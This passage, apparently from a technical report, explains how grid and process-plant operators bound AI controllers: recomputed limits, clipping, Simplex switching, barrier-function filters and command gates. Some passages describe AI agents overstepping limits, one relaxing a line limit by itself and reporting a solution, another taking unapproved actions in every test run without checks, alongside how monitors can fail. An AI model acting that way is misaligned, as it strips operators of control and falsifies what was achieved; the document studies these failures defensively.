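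The result depends heavily on the margin. A presentation by the Western Australian Government (2020) uses an 8% margin in an example, which here would lower the line limit to 368 MW and the permitted increase from 25 MW to 5 MW. Engineers should also check whether the margin already includes meter error, because subtracting another 5 MW would then count the same error twice. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *WEM Procedure* (2023), a consultation document, covers sources of error, statistical analysis and risk assessment in its chapter on operating margins.

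AEMO uses the same arithmetic to dispatch generators. In an example from AEMO's *Constraint Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of generators may together increase the flow on a line by no more than the line's rating minus its measured flow. The dispatch program receives an updated value of this headroom for each run.

A figure like 0.6 comes from a load flow, a calculation of the power on every line in the network, and is valid only for the network modelled. If a parallel line goes out of service, more of the battery's power flows through the remaining line. A draft of AEMO's *Constraint Formulation Guidelines* (2022) therefore groups constraints into sets for normal operation and for outages, and staff switch between them. The process-state row in the table serves the same purpose more crudely, by withdrawing permission when any line is out.

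### Fixed limits and recomputed limits

The 25 MW in the example is a recomputed limit, because it changes with the flow on the line. A fixed limit has to be safe in the worst hour of the year. Without the battery, the line would carry 336 MW now, so 65 MW of battery output would be safe. If the line would carry up to 354 MW without the battery in the worst hour, a fixed limit must hold the battery's output to (375 − 354) / 0.6 = 35 MW all year.

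Fixed limits waste capacity, but they are easy to check because an engineer can test the controller against them once. They also stay the same when a sensor fails. A recomputed limit depends on its data, so a faulty sensor can make it too high. If the meter sticks at 300 MW while the line carries 370 MW, the calculation allows the battery to rise to its full 100 MW, which takes the line to 406 MW, above its rating. The rate limit delays this by only about a quarter of an hour.

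There are two ways to recompute a line limit. An open-loop calculation works out the flow from a model of the network, while a feedback calculation starts from the measured flow and uses the model only to work out the change in flow. According to the Western Australian Government's presentation, the open-loop form has errors because its equations are simplified, needs a detailed model and many measurements, and works only in a limited range of conditions. The feedback form needs less modelling but depends more on one meter.

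Electricity distributors in Australia already adjust customers' power export limits as local network capacity changes. Researchers call these limits dynamic operating envelopes. *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge* (2026) names SA Power Networks, AusNet Services and Energy Queensland as distributors that do this.

Forecast errors can make such limits too tight or too loose. *Prosumer-Centric Flexible Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Low-Voltage Distribution Networks* (2026) shows that uncertain solar output and demand can lead to unnecessary cuts in generation. Its more flexible limits reduced these cuts and kept voltages within bounds in a test on a modified Australian network model. But *Risk Assessment of Fair Multi-Period Dynamic Operating Envelopes under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the limits are not meant to rule out voltage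 violations entirely, and that researchers have written little about how much risk a looser or tighter limit carries. *Allocation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Radial Distribution Networks* (2026) shows that the limits also differ significantly between linear and non-linear network models, and depend on whether line heating or voltage is the constraint.

A sensible design uses both kinds of limit and applies whichever is tighter. With a fixed 80 MW limit on the battery, the stuck meter would still let the line exceed its 380 MW limit, but the flow would stop at 394 MW, below the rating.

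### When no action satisfies every limit

Sometimes the limits conflict. Suppose a generator trips and the measured flow on the line jumps to 390 MW while the battery is discharging at 40 MW. Allowing for meter error, the battery's output has to change by (380 − 395) / 0.6 = −25 MW, to 15 MW. But the battery's owner has promised at least 30 MW to support the voltage in a nearby town, so no setpoint meets both requirements.

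Holding the last setpoint is a poor default here because it leaves the overload unchanged. The permit could require the controller to lower the battery to 30 MW, which keeps the promise and reduces the overload, and then call an operator. The operator can decide whether to let the line run above its limit for twenty minutes or have the town accept a lower voltage. The permit must also specify what happens if the operator doesn't answer.

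An AI agent that formulates its own optimisation problem could instead raise the line limit to 395 MW and report a solution. An ordinary reinforcement-learning controller cannot make this unauthorised relaxation, described earlier, because it has no means of changing the limit. Zhang and colleagues would authorise in advance which kinds of problem the agent may pose, which limits it may relax and how far, what path the system may take, and how much the agent may promise to other parties. They would also add an external veto that applies to the problem the agent poses instead of the action it takes.

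Grid operators relax limits automatically, but under rules that people have agreed beforehand. AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) assigns each type of constraint a penalty in dollars per megawatt-hour. When the dispatch program cannot satisfy all constraints, it minimises total cost and so breaks those with the lowest penalties first. AEMO also publishes how far each result exceeded its limit.

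Even with this ranking, the program might overload a line because the penalty costs less than relieving it. A generator that adds only 0.05 MW to the line for each megawatt it produces would have to cut its output by 20 MW to relieve the line by 1 MW. AEMO therefore keeps the program from relieving a line with any generator that adds less than 0.07 MW to it per megawatt produced. A reinforcement-learning agent whose reward includes a penalty for overloads makes similar trades, so a penalty in training cannot replace a limit.

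It is also clear who may change the rules. In Western Australia, a market rule expressly allows AEMO to relax constraints when dispatch has no feasible solution (AEMO, *Relaxed Constraints*, 2025). AEMO must publish any urgent change to the dispatch program there, along with the reasons (AEMO, *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm*). When AEMO revised the penalties in the larger eastern market in September 2025, it gave three days' notice (reproduced in WattClarity, *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors*, 2025).

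A ranking of this kind suits conflicts that people can foresee and judge the same way each time. If the right answer for the town in the example depends on whether its hospital is running on backup power that day, a person should make the decision.

### Many controllers at once

Limiting each controller separately does not limit their combined effect. Suppose two batteries beside the line have separate controllers, and each controller calculates that it may add 25 MW. Together the batteries increase the flow on the line by 30 MW, to 390 MW. This exceeds the line's limit, even though both commands were within their permits. A third battery would raise the flow to 405 MW, above the line's rating. After the next measurement, all three controllers may cut back too much at once, and the flow can start to swing.

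The operator can prevent this by dividing the headroom in advance. After the allowance for meter error, the line has 15 MW left. If the first battery gets 9 MW of that and the second 6 MW, they may add 15 MW and 10 MW respectively. *Peer-to-Peer Energy Markets With Uniform Pricing* (2025) gives the general rule that if the participants' shares *w*ᵢ add up to the network limit ν, and each participant *i* keeps its load on the network *g*ᵢ ≤ *w*ᵢ, then Σ*g*ᵢ ≤ ν. But when the first battery is empty, its 9 MW go unused until someone reallocates them.

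Dividing the headroom is harder when the effects of two controllers cancel out. Suppose one battery pushes power east along a line and another pushes it west. An engineer who tests the network with both batteries off and with both at full output finds no overload, but the line may overload when only one is running. *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes* makes a similar point about methods that build a permitted region from a limited number of calculated points. These methods ensure that the calculated points are safe, but not necessarily every point in the region.

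Controllers can also promise the same capacity twice. One agent may offer 20 MW of a battery to the transmission operator as reserve while another offers the same 20 MW to the local distributor. Each promise is within its limit, but only one can be kept. Zhang and colleagues propose a shared ledger in which every promise refers to a specific physical quantity that nobody else can claim.

RAND's simulations, mentioned earlier, model interactions on a larger scale. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing model of generators and load aggregators, which are companies that manage demand for groups of customers. Generators pay to produce power, and aggregators earn money when their customers use it. Both pay a large penalty when total production and consumption differ. In each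 round, the program picks one generator or aggregator at random to change its output or demand, unless a simulated communication fault has cut it off.

The operator chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*T* · *u*(*a*)), where *u* is the payoff and *T* sets how strongly the choice favours actions with higher payoffs. Low-payoff actions are unlikely but do occur. An operator with AI can choose from its full range of actions, while one without AI can choose only actions close to its current one. Tapia and colleagues tested 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI-equipped operators of each type, and also six of one type alone. They ran each case 50 times, with 1,000 rounds per run.

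Tapia and colleagues measured the grid's performance with a total score whose best value was about zero. With one or three AI-equipped operators of each type, the runs ended on average at about −15,000 or −16,000. With more of them, the score improved faster at first, but more of the runs then drifted towards a poor, stable state at about −4.5 million. One large mistake could start the decline, because the operators chosen next could not always compensate for it. They also gave the AI-equipped operators faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger preference for the best action, one at a time, and none of these changes caused this decline.

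When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI-equipped operators to actions near their current one, the runs settled at about −970,000. This avoided the worst outcome but was much worse than the result with a few unrestricted AI operators. They think a somewhat wider limit might do better. The result supports limiting how far each controller can move at once, though it does not show what the limit should be.

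The experiment has serious limitations. The model does not include overloaded lines, the team could not fully reproduce the earlier results it built on, and RAND released the paper before formal peer review. The model represents "AI" only as a wider choice of actions, with no trained controller. In the working paper, operators without AI seem to have steadied the grid because their mistakes were small, but RAND left this out of its article for general readers. RAND wants regulators to require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system. Those reports would help an operator who has to divide a line's capacity among controllers.

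### Authority that changes with evidence

A permit can also change depending on what the controller and its sensors report. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a runtime assurance contract, a set of rules for how new evidence changes what an AI agent may do. Before each important action, the contract applies several mandatory tests called gates. For the battery, one gate could check the age of the line reading, and another could check that the model is the approved version. Each gate returns pass, fail or unknown, and the action goes ahead only if they all return pass.

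The alternative is to add the warnings into one score. Zabolotnii cites an example from a software vendor's documentation in which the weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the blocking threshold is 0.6, so no single warning can block an action, however serious it is. He compared the two methods on constructed cases in which an AI agent edits software. The score let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked, and the gates let through none. But he also proves that, for simple yes-or-no warnings, the score gives the same results as the gates if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any single warning is then enough to block.

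Missing tests are a bigger problem. An AI model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates, and the gates let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions. After Zabolotnii removed the cases that his tests were never meant to catch or that his setup had mishandled, the gates still let through 16 of the remaining 62. A plant has the same problem with a hazard that no sensor measures. All the cases were synthetic, and none involved a plant or a grid.

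In Zabolotnii's contract, low confidence may reduce the agent's authority, but high confidence never removes a check. The agent cannot change its own limits. A human approval lapses if the data, the rules or the model change before the action. If a required reviewer is not available in time, the action waits or stops.

Automatically reducing authority is easy to justify for one battery. If the line reading is too old, the permitted increase drops from 25 MW to zero. Zabolotnii acknowledges that blocking an action can itself cause harm, for example through downtime. On a grid, one failed data feed could cause hundreds of batteries to lose authority at once while they are supporting the voltage. The permit should therefore specify whether a battery that loses its authority holds its output or reduces it slowly.

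The case for expanding the limits automatically is that the first limits are cautious guesses, and every month of waiting for a review wastes capacity. A written rule may also be stricter than a manager under pressure to raise output. After a temporary fault, it makes sense to restore the earlier limits automatically because people have already approved them.

Expanding the controller's authority beyond the approved limits is much harder to defend. A month without a harmful command is weak evidence, because by the calculation in the protection-layer example, it shows with 95% confidence only that the controller issues fewer than about 36 harmful commands a year. Operating a controller that may move only 20 MW at a time also provides no evidence of how it would behave with 60 MW. Zhang and colleagues add that autonomy earned under normal conditions must still be justified with evidence from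 rare ones, not with accumulated running hours. They also want a new validation whenever the agent's memory or tools change and, for the highest level of autonomy, records of drills in which staff took over.

These are reasons to let the system reduce authority and restore approved limits by itself, but to require a named engineer's approval for anything beyond them. The system can raise a limit from 25 MW to 33 MW when the flow on the line falls by 5 MW, because the engineer has already approved the formula. Dropping the 5 MW allowance because the meter has been accurate for a month would need new approval, since the engineer may know that the meter tends to fail in hot weather.

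## Enforcing limits on continuous setpoints

A permit takes effect only when a run-time check compares each command with it. If the command is a continuous quantity, such as a valve opening or a battery's output in megawatts, the check can do more than accept or reject it, because an acceptable value is often close to the proposed one. Engineers use three main designs: clipping the command to a permitted range, switching to a trusted controller while the process can still recover, or changing the command by the smallest amount that keeps the process within its limits.

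A controller's setpoints still need to be checked after training. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes between limits that must hold on average and those that must hold at every step. Process plants typically need limits to hold at every step, both while the controller learns and after it goes into service, but standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee this. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) simulates a chemical reactor, modelled on a real incident, that must stay below 480 kelvin. A standard learned controller with a poor starting point exceeded the limit in three of ten test episodes.

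### Clipping to a range

Clipping replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest value inside it:

command sent = min(upper limit, max(lower limit, command proposed))

If a valve may open no further than 80% and the AI proposes 95%, the local controller clips the command to 80%. The limits can be fixed or recomputed, as they were for the battery near the loaded line. Clipping takes a few lines of code and no model of the process. An engineer can test the code completely, and it always produces an answer as long as the lower limit is below the upper one. Commands from every AI controller that sends continuous setpoints should be clipped, even if the plant has other protections.

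Clipping a setpoint to a permitted range limits only the command, and a permitted command can still have a bad effect. For example, a tank can overflow while its valve stays within range. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which an AI controlled the water chillers that cool large buildings. The software could guarantee that the AI's actions stayed within 59 limits, but it could only predict whether measured values, such as water temperature, would stay within another 24.

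Clipping each command separately can also miss a limit that several commands share, just as separate permits for the two batteries did not protect the line. An AI that learns from its own operation needs to receive the clipped command, or it will attribute the result to the original command, which never reached the pump.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture limits both a command's value and its effect on the process. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes its three parts. An advanced controller, which can be an AI, normally runs the process. A decision module monitors the process and switches to a simpler baseline controller if staying with the advanced one could soon break a limit. Engineers have to prove that the baseline controller and the decision module work, but they don't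 have to prove anything about the AI.

The hard part is choosing when to switch. The decision module must check more than whether the next state is within limits, because a process has inertia and can reach a state that is within limits but from which no control action can prevent a violation.

The following tank is an illustration, and its figures are invented. The level must stay at or below 90%. The controllers measure it every five minutes, and the outlet valve moves within seconds. With the outlet shut, the largest possible inflow raises the level by 1.5 percentage points a minute. If the inflow surges just after a measurement, it can take 5 minutes to detect the rise and stop it. The decision module must therefore switch at

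90 − 1.5 × 5 = 82.5%

Suppose the level is 80%, and the AI proposes a valve opening that will raise it by 5 points before the next measurement. The module allows this because 80% is below the switching level. The next measurement is 85%, so the trusted controller takes over and opens the outlet.

The calculation is easy to check but can easily go wrong. If detecting and stopping the rise takes 6 minutes, the switching level falls to 81%. If the level sensor may read 1 point low, the engineer must subtract another point. The method also wastes capacity, since the AI can never use the top 7.5 points of the tank, and the AI loses all control even when opening the valve slightly wider might have been enough. The trusted controller also needs careful design, including rules for giving control back, which a later section covers.

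For a process with linear equations and linear limits, engineers can calculate a baseline controller and a switching rule with standard methods. Mehmood and colleagues point out that no such direct method exists for nonlinear processes, which include most chemical plants. Their black-box version therefore drops the requirement to prove the baseline controller in advance. It checks a complete escape plan at every step instead:

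1. The AI proposes a command.
2. A backup planner, which may itself be unreliable, builds a sequence that starts with this command and continues with commands meant to bring the process to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If the process stays within its limits throughout, and would stay there if the last command continued forever, the module stores the sequence. Otherwise it keeps the one it stored before.
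4. The module sends the first command of the stored sequence to the process and deletes it from the sequence, unless it is the only one left.
5. The process moves, the sensors measure the result, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the tank's present inflow adds 6 points in five minutes, and the outlet removes 1 point for every 10% that the valve is open. The AI proposes a 10% opening, which should raise the level by 5 points, from 80% to 85%. The backup plan is to use that opening for one step and then open the valve fully. With the largest inflow of 7.5 points, the level would rise to 86.5% and then fall by 2.5 points per step. If only the upper limit matters, the plan is safe and the module allows the AI's command. At 85%, the AI proposes 10% again. The level could now reach 91.5%, so the module rejects the new plan and carries out the rest of the old one, which opens the valve fully.

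Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the process starts with a safe stored sequence and the module accepts only safe sequences, the process never leaves its limits, whatever the AI and the planner do. This holds because every command comes from the stored sequence, and a safe sequence remains safe after the process carries out its first command. The guarantee also holds when a check is slow, because the module can abandon the unfinished simulation and use the stored sequence.

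A module that rejected every command would also satisfy the theorem, so the paper also proves that the AI keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a way back to safety and the planner and the module always find it. The tests used simulated robots and groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. A robot can stop and an aircraft can fly in circles, but a grid has no equivalent safe state in which to wait. Before this method can be used in a plant, someone has to work out which state the process can stay in indefinitely.

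### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter avoids the all-or-nothing switch. It usually relies on a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive when the process is within its limits and zero at the edge. For the tank, *h* is 90 minus the level. At every step, the filter requires

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · *h*(now)

where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that sets how much of the remaining distance the process may use up in one step. At a level of 80%, *h* is 10. With γ = 0.2, the next *h* must be at least 8, so the level may rise by 2 points, and the filter cuts the AI's proposed rise of 5 points to 2. In the next step the level may rise by 1.6 points, and then by 1.28. After *n* steps, *h* is at least (1 − γ)ⁿ times its starting value. This is never negative, so the level can approach 90% but not pass it.

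To find the command, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (*u* − *u*_AI)²

subject to *h*(next state under *u*) ≥ (1 − γ) · *h*(now) and *u*_min ≤ *u* ≤ *u*_max

Here *u*_AI is the command the AI proposes and *u* is the command the filter sends. The inflow adds 6 points, so the outlet has to remove at least 4, which takes an opening of 40%. The AI proposed 10%, so the filter raises the command to 40%, the nearest value that meets the condition. If the AI had proposed 60%, the filter would have sent that command unchanged. With several valves or pumps, the filter minimises the sum of the squared changes, and it can include a shared limit, such as the capacity of a common power supply.

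With γ = 1, the filter would allow the full 5-point rise, because the level would still be below 90%. With γ = 0.05, it would allow a rise of only half a point. A small γ leaves more margin for unexpected changes, but it also makes the filter intervene when the process is still far from the limit.

Research on grids often uses a continuous-time version, where the limit on how fast *h* may fall shrinks as *h* approaches zero. If that limit is *a* · *h* and the computer acts every Δ*t* seconds, γ is roughly *a* · Δ*t*. The approximation is accurate only for short steps, which is one reason a proof in continuous time may not hold for the computer that runs the filter.

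Checking only one step ahead is also not enough if the equipment responds slowly. Suppose the tank's valve is 20% open and can open by only 20 percentage points per step. The AI again proposes 10%. With the largest inflow, the level rises to 86.5%, which is below the limit, so a check of only the next state would approve the command. But because the valve can then open to at most 30% in the following step, the level rises another 4.5 points to 91%, and the tank could overflow.

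A predictive safety filter solves this by simulating several steps and finding the command closest to the AI's proposal that still lets the process reach safety if the valve opens as fast as it can. In this example, that command is an opening of about 22%, which leads to a peak level of 89.9%. The barrier method can also handle the delay, but *h* must then account for the valve's position as well as the level. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) addresses a harder version on grids, where a command reaches the voltage through a chain of devices that each add a delay. The filter in that paper has to limit how fast *h* changes, how fast that rate changes, and so on, through as many as five levels.

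A predictive filter needs a model to simulate. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning the numbers in the filter's optimisation problem without building a model first. They keep the problem's structure so that they can still certify the result, and they report fewer safety problems than with a conventional filter in numerical tests.

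*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two look-ahead safety filters on a robotics benchmark. The filter that used a learned estimate of safety greatly reduced violations but could not guarantee safety. The filter that simulated the escape had no violations, partly because the simulated car could always stop and was safe when stopped. Computing safety exactly, instead of learning an estimate, becomes impractical with more than six continuous variables, and a refinery or a grid has far more.

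All of these filters need a nearby safe value to substitute for an unsafe one. A breaker can only be open or closed, so a check on discrete commands, such as the one-step simulation in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), rejects an unsafe action instead of adjusting it.

### What the guarantees assume

The proofs hold only if the model is correct, disturbances stay within a known bound, the sensors are accurate, and the optimisation problem has a solution. In the tank, each of these conditions can fail separately.

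If the outlet is partly blocked and removes only half as much liquid as the model predicts, a valve opening of 40% lets the level rise by 4 points instead of 2. This does no harm when the level is at 80%. When it is at 89%, the filter opens the valve to 58%. The model predicts a rise of 0.2 points, but the level rises by 3.1 points to 92.1%.

Learned models can be wrong in less obvious ways. Early versions of Luo and colleagues' chiller model often ignored the commands and based their predictions on the state of the building alone. The building's old controller had rarely varied many of its commands, so the training data contained little information about their effects. A filter that relied on such a model would treat safe and unsafe commands alike. The team found the fault by changing one command at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as cooling experts expected.

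A larger disturbance than expected has an effect similar to that of a wrong model. If the level is at 89%, a jump in the inflow from 6 to 7.5 points takes it to 90.7%. The engineer can prevent this by making the filter always assume the largest inflow, but then the valve has to open to 55% instead of 40% when the level is 80%. This restricts the AI at every step to protect against a surge that may come once a year. Someone also has to decide what the largest inflow is.

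A false sensor reading defeats the filter without any sign of trouble. Suppose the sensor reads 5 points low, showing 83% when the true level is 88%. The filter allows rises of 1.4 and then 1.12 points, which take the true level to 90.5% while the display shows 85.5%. The Simplex switch also fails because it would not act until the true level reached 87.5%, and a surge from there could take the tank to 95%. As in the protection-layer calculation, a check that shares a sensor with the AI is not independent of it.

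Sometimes no command meets the condition. If a blockage limits the outlet to 5 points per step and the inflow is 7.5, the level rises by at least 2.5 points even with the valve fully open. At 80%, the filter permits only 2. Many filters therefore include a slack variable ξ, which measures how far the condition has to give way:

minimise (*u* − *u*_AI)² + κ · ξ²

subject to *h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · *h*(now) − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0

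A large κ makes the filter use as little slack as possible. The filter now always returns an answer, but the guarantee no longer applies when ξ is above zero. In the tank, slack appears at 80%, 20 minutes before the level would reach 90%. An alarm on ξ could give an operator useful warning, whereas the operator could miss the problem if the filter uses slack without reporting it.

The proofs usually also assume that the process starts within its limits. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) tested a simple predictive filter on a simulated electric vehicle. In ordinary runs, the filter hardly changed anything. When runs deliberately started from extreme positions, it intervened often but could not prevent every violation.

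### Experiments on grids and process plants

The recent grid and process-plant experiments described here are all simulations. Albustami and colleagues placed their filter around ordinary generator controls, without AI. The filter adjusts the targets of the devices that control each generator's voltage and power, and it would treat a learned controller's commands the same way.

On a test grid with four generators, a rapid rise in load pushed a voltage out of its permitted band when the filter was not used. With the filter, all the supervised voltages and generator speeds stayed within their limits, although the filter needed some slack during the worst part. When a generator tripped on the same grid, the filter reduced the shortfall in *h* by only about a quarter, because it was not allowed to move the generators' power targets far enough.

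The results on a ten-generator grid also depended on available power and control range. When the load rose by 15% in one second, the filter cut the worst voltage violation by a factor of about 5.6 but could not eliminate it. When the load rose by 20% in two seconds, the unfiltered simulation collapsed, while the filtered one did not collapse but had voltages outside the band. Albustami and colleagues describe this as preventing a collapse and don't claim that the filter enforced the voltage limits. They also had to leave out two generators whose voltages were too low from the start and all points on the grid without a generator to control the voltage.

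Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, tested a filter for inverters, the electronics that connect batteries and solar farms to the grid. An inverter that supports the frequency changes its power in proportion to the frequency deviation, much as a governor does. The filter adds a correction *z*:

power = scheduled power − *D* · (frequency deviation) + *z*

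The exact correction depends on information from the whole grid, which no inverter has in time. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese therefore use a local approximation that needs only the frequency at the inverter and how fast it is changing. The approximation follows the exact correction with a lag. In simulations of the same ten-generator grid, lags of up to about 0.012 seconds caused no frequency violations. With longer lags, violations appeared and grew. They began at shorter lags in a detailed model of the grid than in the simplified one used to design the filter, so an engineer who tested only the simplified model would have chosen a lag that was too long.

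In a later test, the inverters had realistic power limits. After a sudden increase in load, the frequency at one inverter fell below its lower limit because the filter's commands required more power than the inverters could supply. Better software cannot solve this, because a battery already at full output cannot supply more power. The operator has to hold some power in reserve for the filter to use.

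A low violation rate can also come from an easy test. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated grid tasks, includes one in which learned controllers manage batteries, solar panels and flexible loads. On familiar data, two of these controllers cut power losses from 0.2052 to 0.1974 MW, or 3.8%, with almost no voltage violations. But there were almost none without control either, so the result is weak evidence that the controllers would keep the voltage within limits on a difficult day. A third version, trained with an explicit budget for violations, used the equipment less aggressively.

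Few of these experiments measure how much a filter reduces performance. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, but on standard control exercises rather than plants. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, the filter cut the learned controller's violations from 23% of steps to zero, while its score barely changed, from 88.5 to 88.6. Penalising violations during training worked much worse, with a violation rate of 22% and an average score of 54.4. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and a cart is far simpler than a distillation column.

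How often the filter changed a command and how often it needed slack were recorded in the same experiments. A plant should ask for both numbers along with the violation rate. If the filter changes most commands, the AI is contributing little, and the plant may be better off with a simpler controller.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole controller before it goes into service instead of checking each command. The method approves a controller, rejects it or reaches no verdict, and a conventional controller runs the plant unless the AI is approved. In tests on a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant simulation long used as a benchmark, it reached a verdict for 88.6% of the controllers. Of those it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. A controller counts as safe if it fails in no more than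 5% of the test scenarios, so an approved controller can still fail, and the plant needs a run-time check as well.

Researchers have done little so far to combine these methods with newer kinds of AI. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents in power systems and three other fields. In all four, it identifies the limited use of formal verification and run-time monitoring as a gap, along with the lack of safety guarantees when conditions change.

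### Google's cooling controllers

In August 2018, before most of this research appeared, Google announced that an AI had been directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres for some months. An earlier system, from 2016, only made recommendations. Operators told the company that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the autonomous system that resulted.

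Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program estimates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence. It also checks actions against limits that the data centre's operators have written. It then sends the remaining actions with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

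Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the local rules then take over smoothly. The system also leaves AI control automatically if the AI breaks a safety limit. This resembles the Simplex design, but Gamble and Gao do not claim a proof that the switch always happens in time. The on-site check protects against errors in the cloud program and its connection, but a false temperature reading could still pass both checks.

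Google reported that energy savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months, compared with the period before AI control. The company had deliberately limited the AI to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings.

Luo and colleagues, at Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane, describe a later trial in much more detail. The AI controlled the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. The software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings within the action limits. Ten neural networks then predicted energy use and the 24 measurements that had limits over the next 15 minutes.

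For a measurement with an upper limit, a combination stayed in the running only if

average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F. A combination with an average prediction of 44.2°F and a spread of 0.5 passes because the sum is 44.7°F. With a spread of 1.0, the sum is 45.2°F and the program discards the combination. The test is stricter when the networks disagree, but it gives little protection when all ten make the same mistake, which can easily happen because they learned from the same data. The same networks also chose the cheapest combination, so an error in them could affect both the choice and the check. Trane's building controls provided a separate check and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

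The team tested the AI for three months at each site, alternating it daily with Trane's existing controller. They ignored the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The savings were smaller on hot days with high demand, when the equipment ran near full capacity and there was less to optimise. Both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so savings over a whole year could differ. But Trane had tuned its own controller before the test, so an average building might save more.

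The AI kept the measured values within their limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. When the limits conflicted and left no permitted combination, the AI handed control back. It also lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. After a shutdown, someone at Trane had to turn a switch by hand before the AI could resume. Luo and colleagues needed long discussions with the building managers to correct the limits, because nobody had needed to write them down so precisely before.

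The chillers also show how a sensor fault can complicate a limit. The temperature sensor in one chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which was used to check that the water met its 45°F limit. The AI learned to set this chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor read 45°F. Capping the setpoint at 45°F would have blocked this correction. But if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F until the AI learned to lower it.

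Luo and colleagues accepted small, occasional violations, which is reasonable when the result is a slightly warm building. The same method would not be acceptable as the only protection against too much pressure in a vessel.

Public evidence has grown slowly since then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the chiller work as two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not classify Google's data-centre controller as reinforcement learning without a public primary source to confirm it. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to the data-centre one, which is some evidence that the controller uses reinforcement learning. For plant safety, the label matters less than the checks, which are similar in both systems.

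The newest claims come from Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for data centres. When thousands of AI chips start work at once, their heat output can jump within seconds, but Phaidra says conventional cooling controllers take three to five minutes to respond. Its reinforcement-learning agent uses the chips' power consumption as an early signal and sends new setpoints to the liquid-cooling units. In a press release, the company reports that in tests at working data centres, the agent made temperature overshoots 75% to 80% smaller than a well-tuned PID controller did, and that the cloud provider CoreWeave is extending it to more of its liquid-cooled equipment. The risk in this application is fairly low because the chips slow themselves down when they get too hot, so a bad setpoint would normally slow computing before it damaged anything.

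## Checking discrete commands before they are sent

Opening a line, cutting off a group of customers and starting a pump are discrete commands, which the control system either sends or withholds. The run-time check must predict what the command would do to the grid and then release or block it, because it cannot substitute a nearby safe value as it could for a continuous setpoint. Researchers call this check a gate.

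### The gate step by step

Suppose an AI agent wants to open a transmission line. A complete gate handles the request as follows:

1. The agent picks a command from a closed list, such as "open line", "shed load", "change generator output" or "do nothing", and fills in its fixed fields. Programmers call these typed commands. The gate refuses anything else.
2. The gate checks that the line exists, that the agent's permit covers it, and that any number is within its allowed range.
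3. The gate copies the current state of the grid, applies the command to the copy and calculates the new flow on every line.
4. The gate compares the result with the limits. No line may exceed its rating, no part of the grid may lose its connection, and no more customers may lose power than the permit allows.
5. If the result passes every test, the gate sends the command. Otherwise it sends nothing and gives an operator the list of limits that the command would have broken.

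Checking commands works only if the agent has no other way to reach the breaker, so the gate holds the credentials for the control system and the agent has none.

The closed list and the field checks matter most for language-model agents, because they produce text and can name a tool that does not exist or leave out a field. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested such checks on an assistant for control-room staff, which works with a model of the Greek transmission grid. The assistant mostly runs analyses. Any action with effects outside the assistant needs an operator's approval, given as a single-use code tied to that exact action and its details.

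In 1,416 test runs by Mylonas and colleagues, four language models never executed an unlisted tool or an unapproved action. Without the checks, one of the models acted without permission in all 45 runs that required approval. Switching off only the field checks let through 18 of 36 badly formed requests. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. They did not make the models better at their tasks, and the main model still failed about 6% of them. A test program played the operator, so the experiment shows that the code stopped unapproved actions, but not that a human would have approved the right ones.

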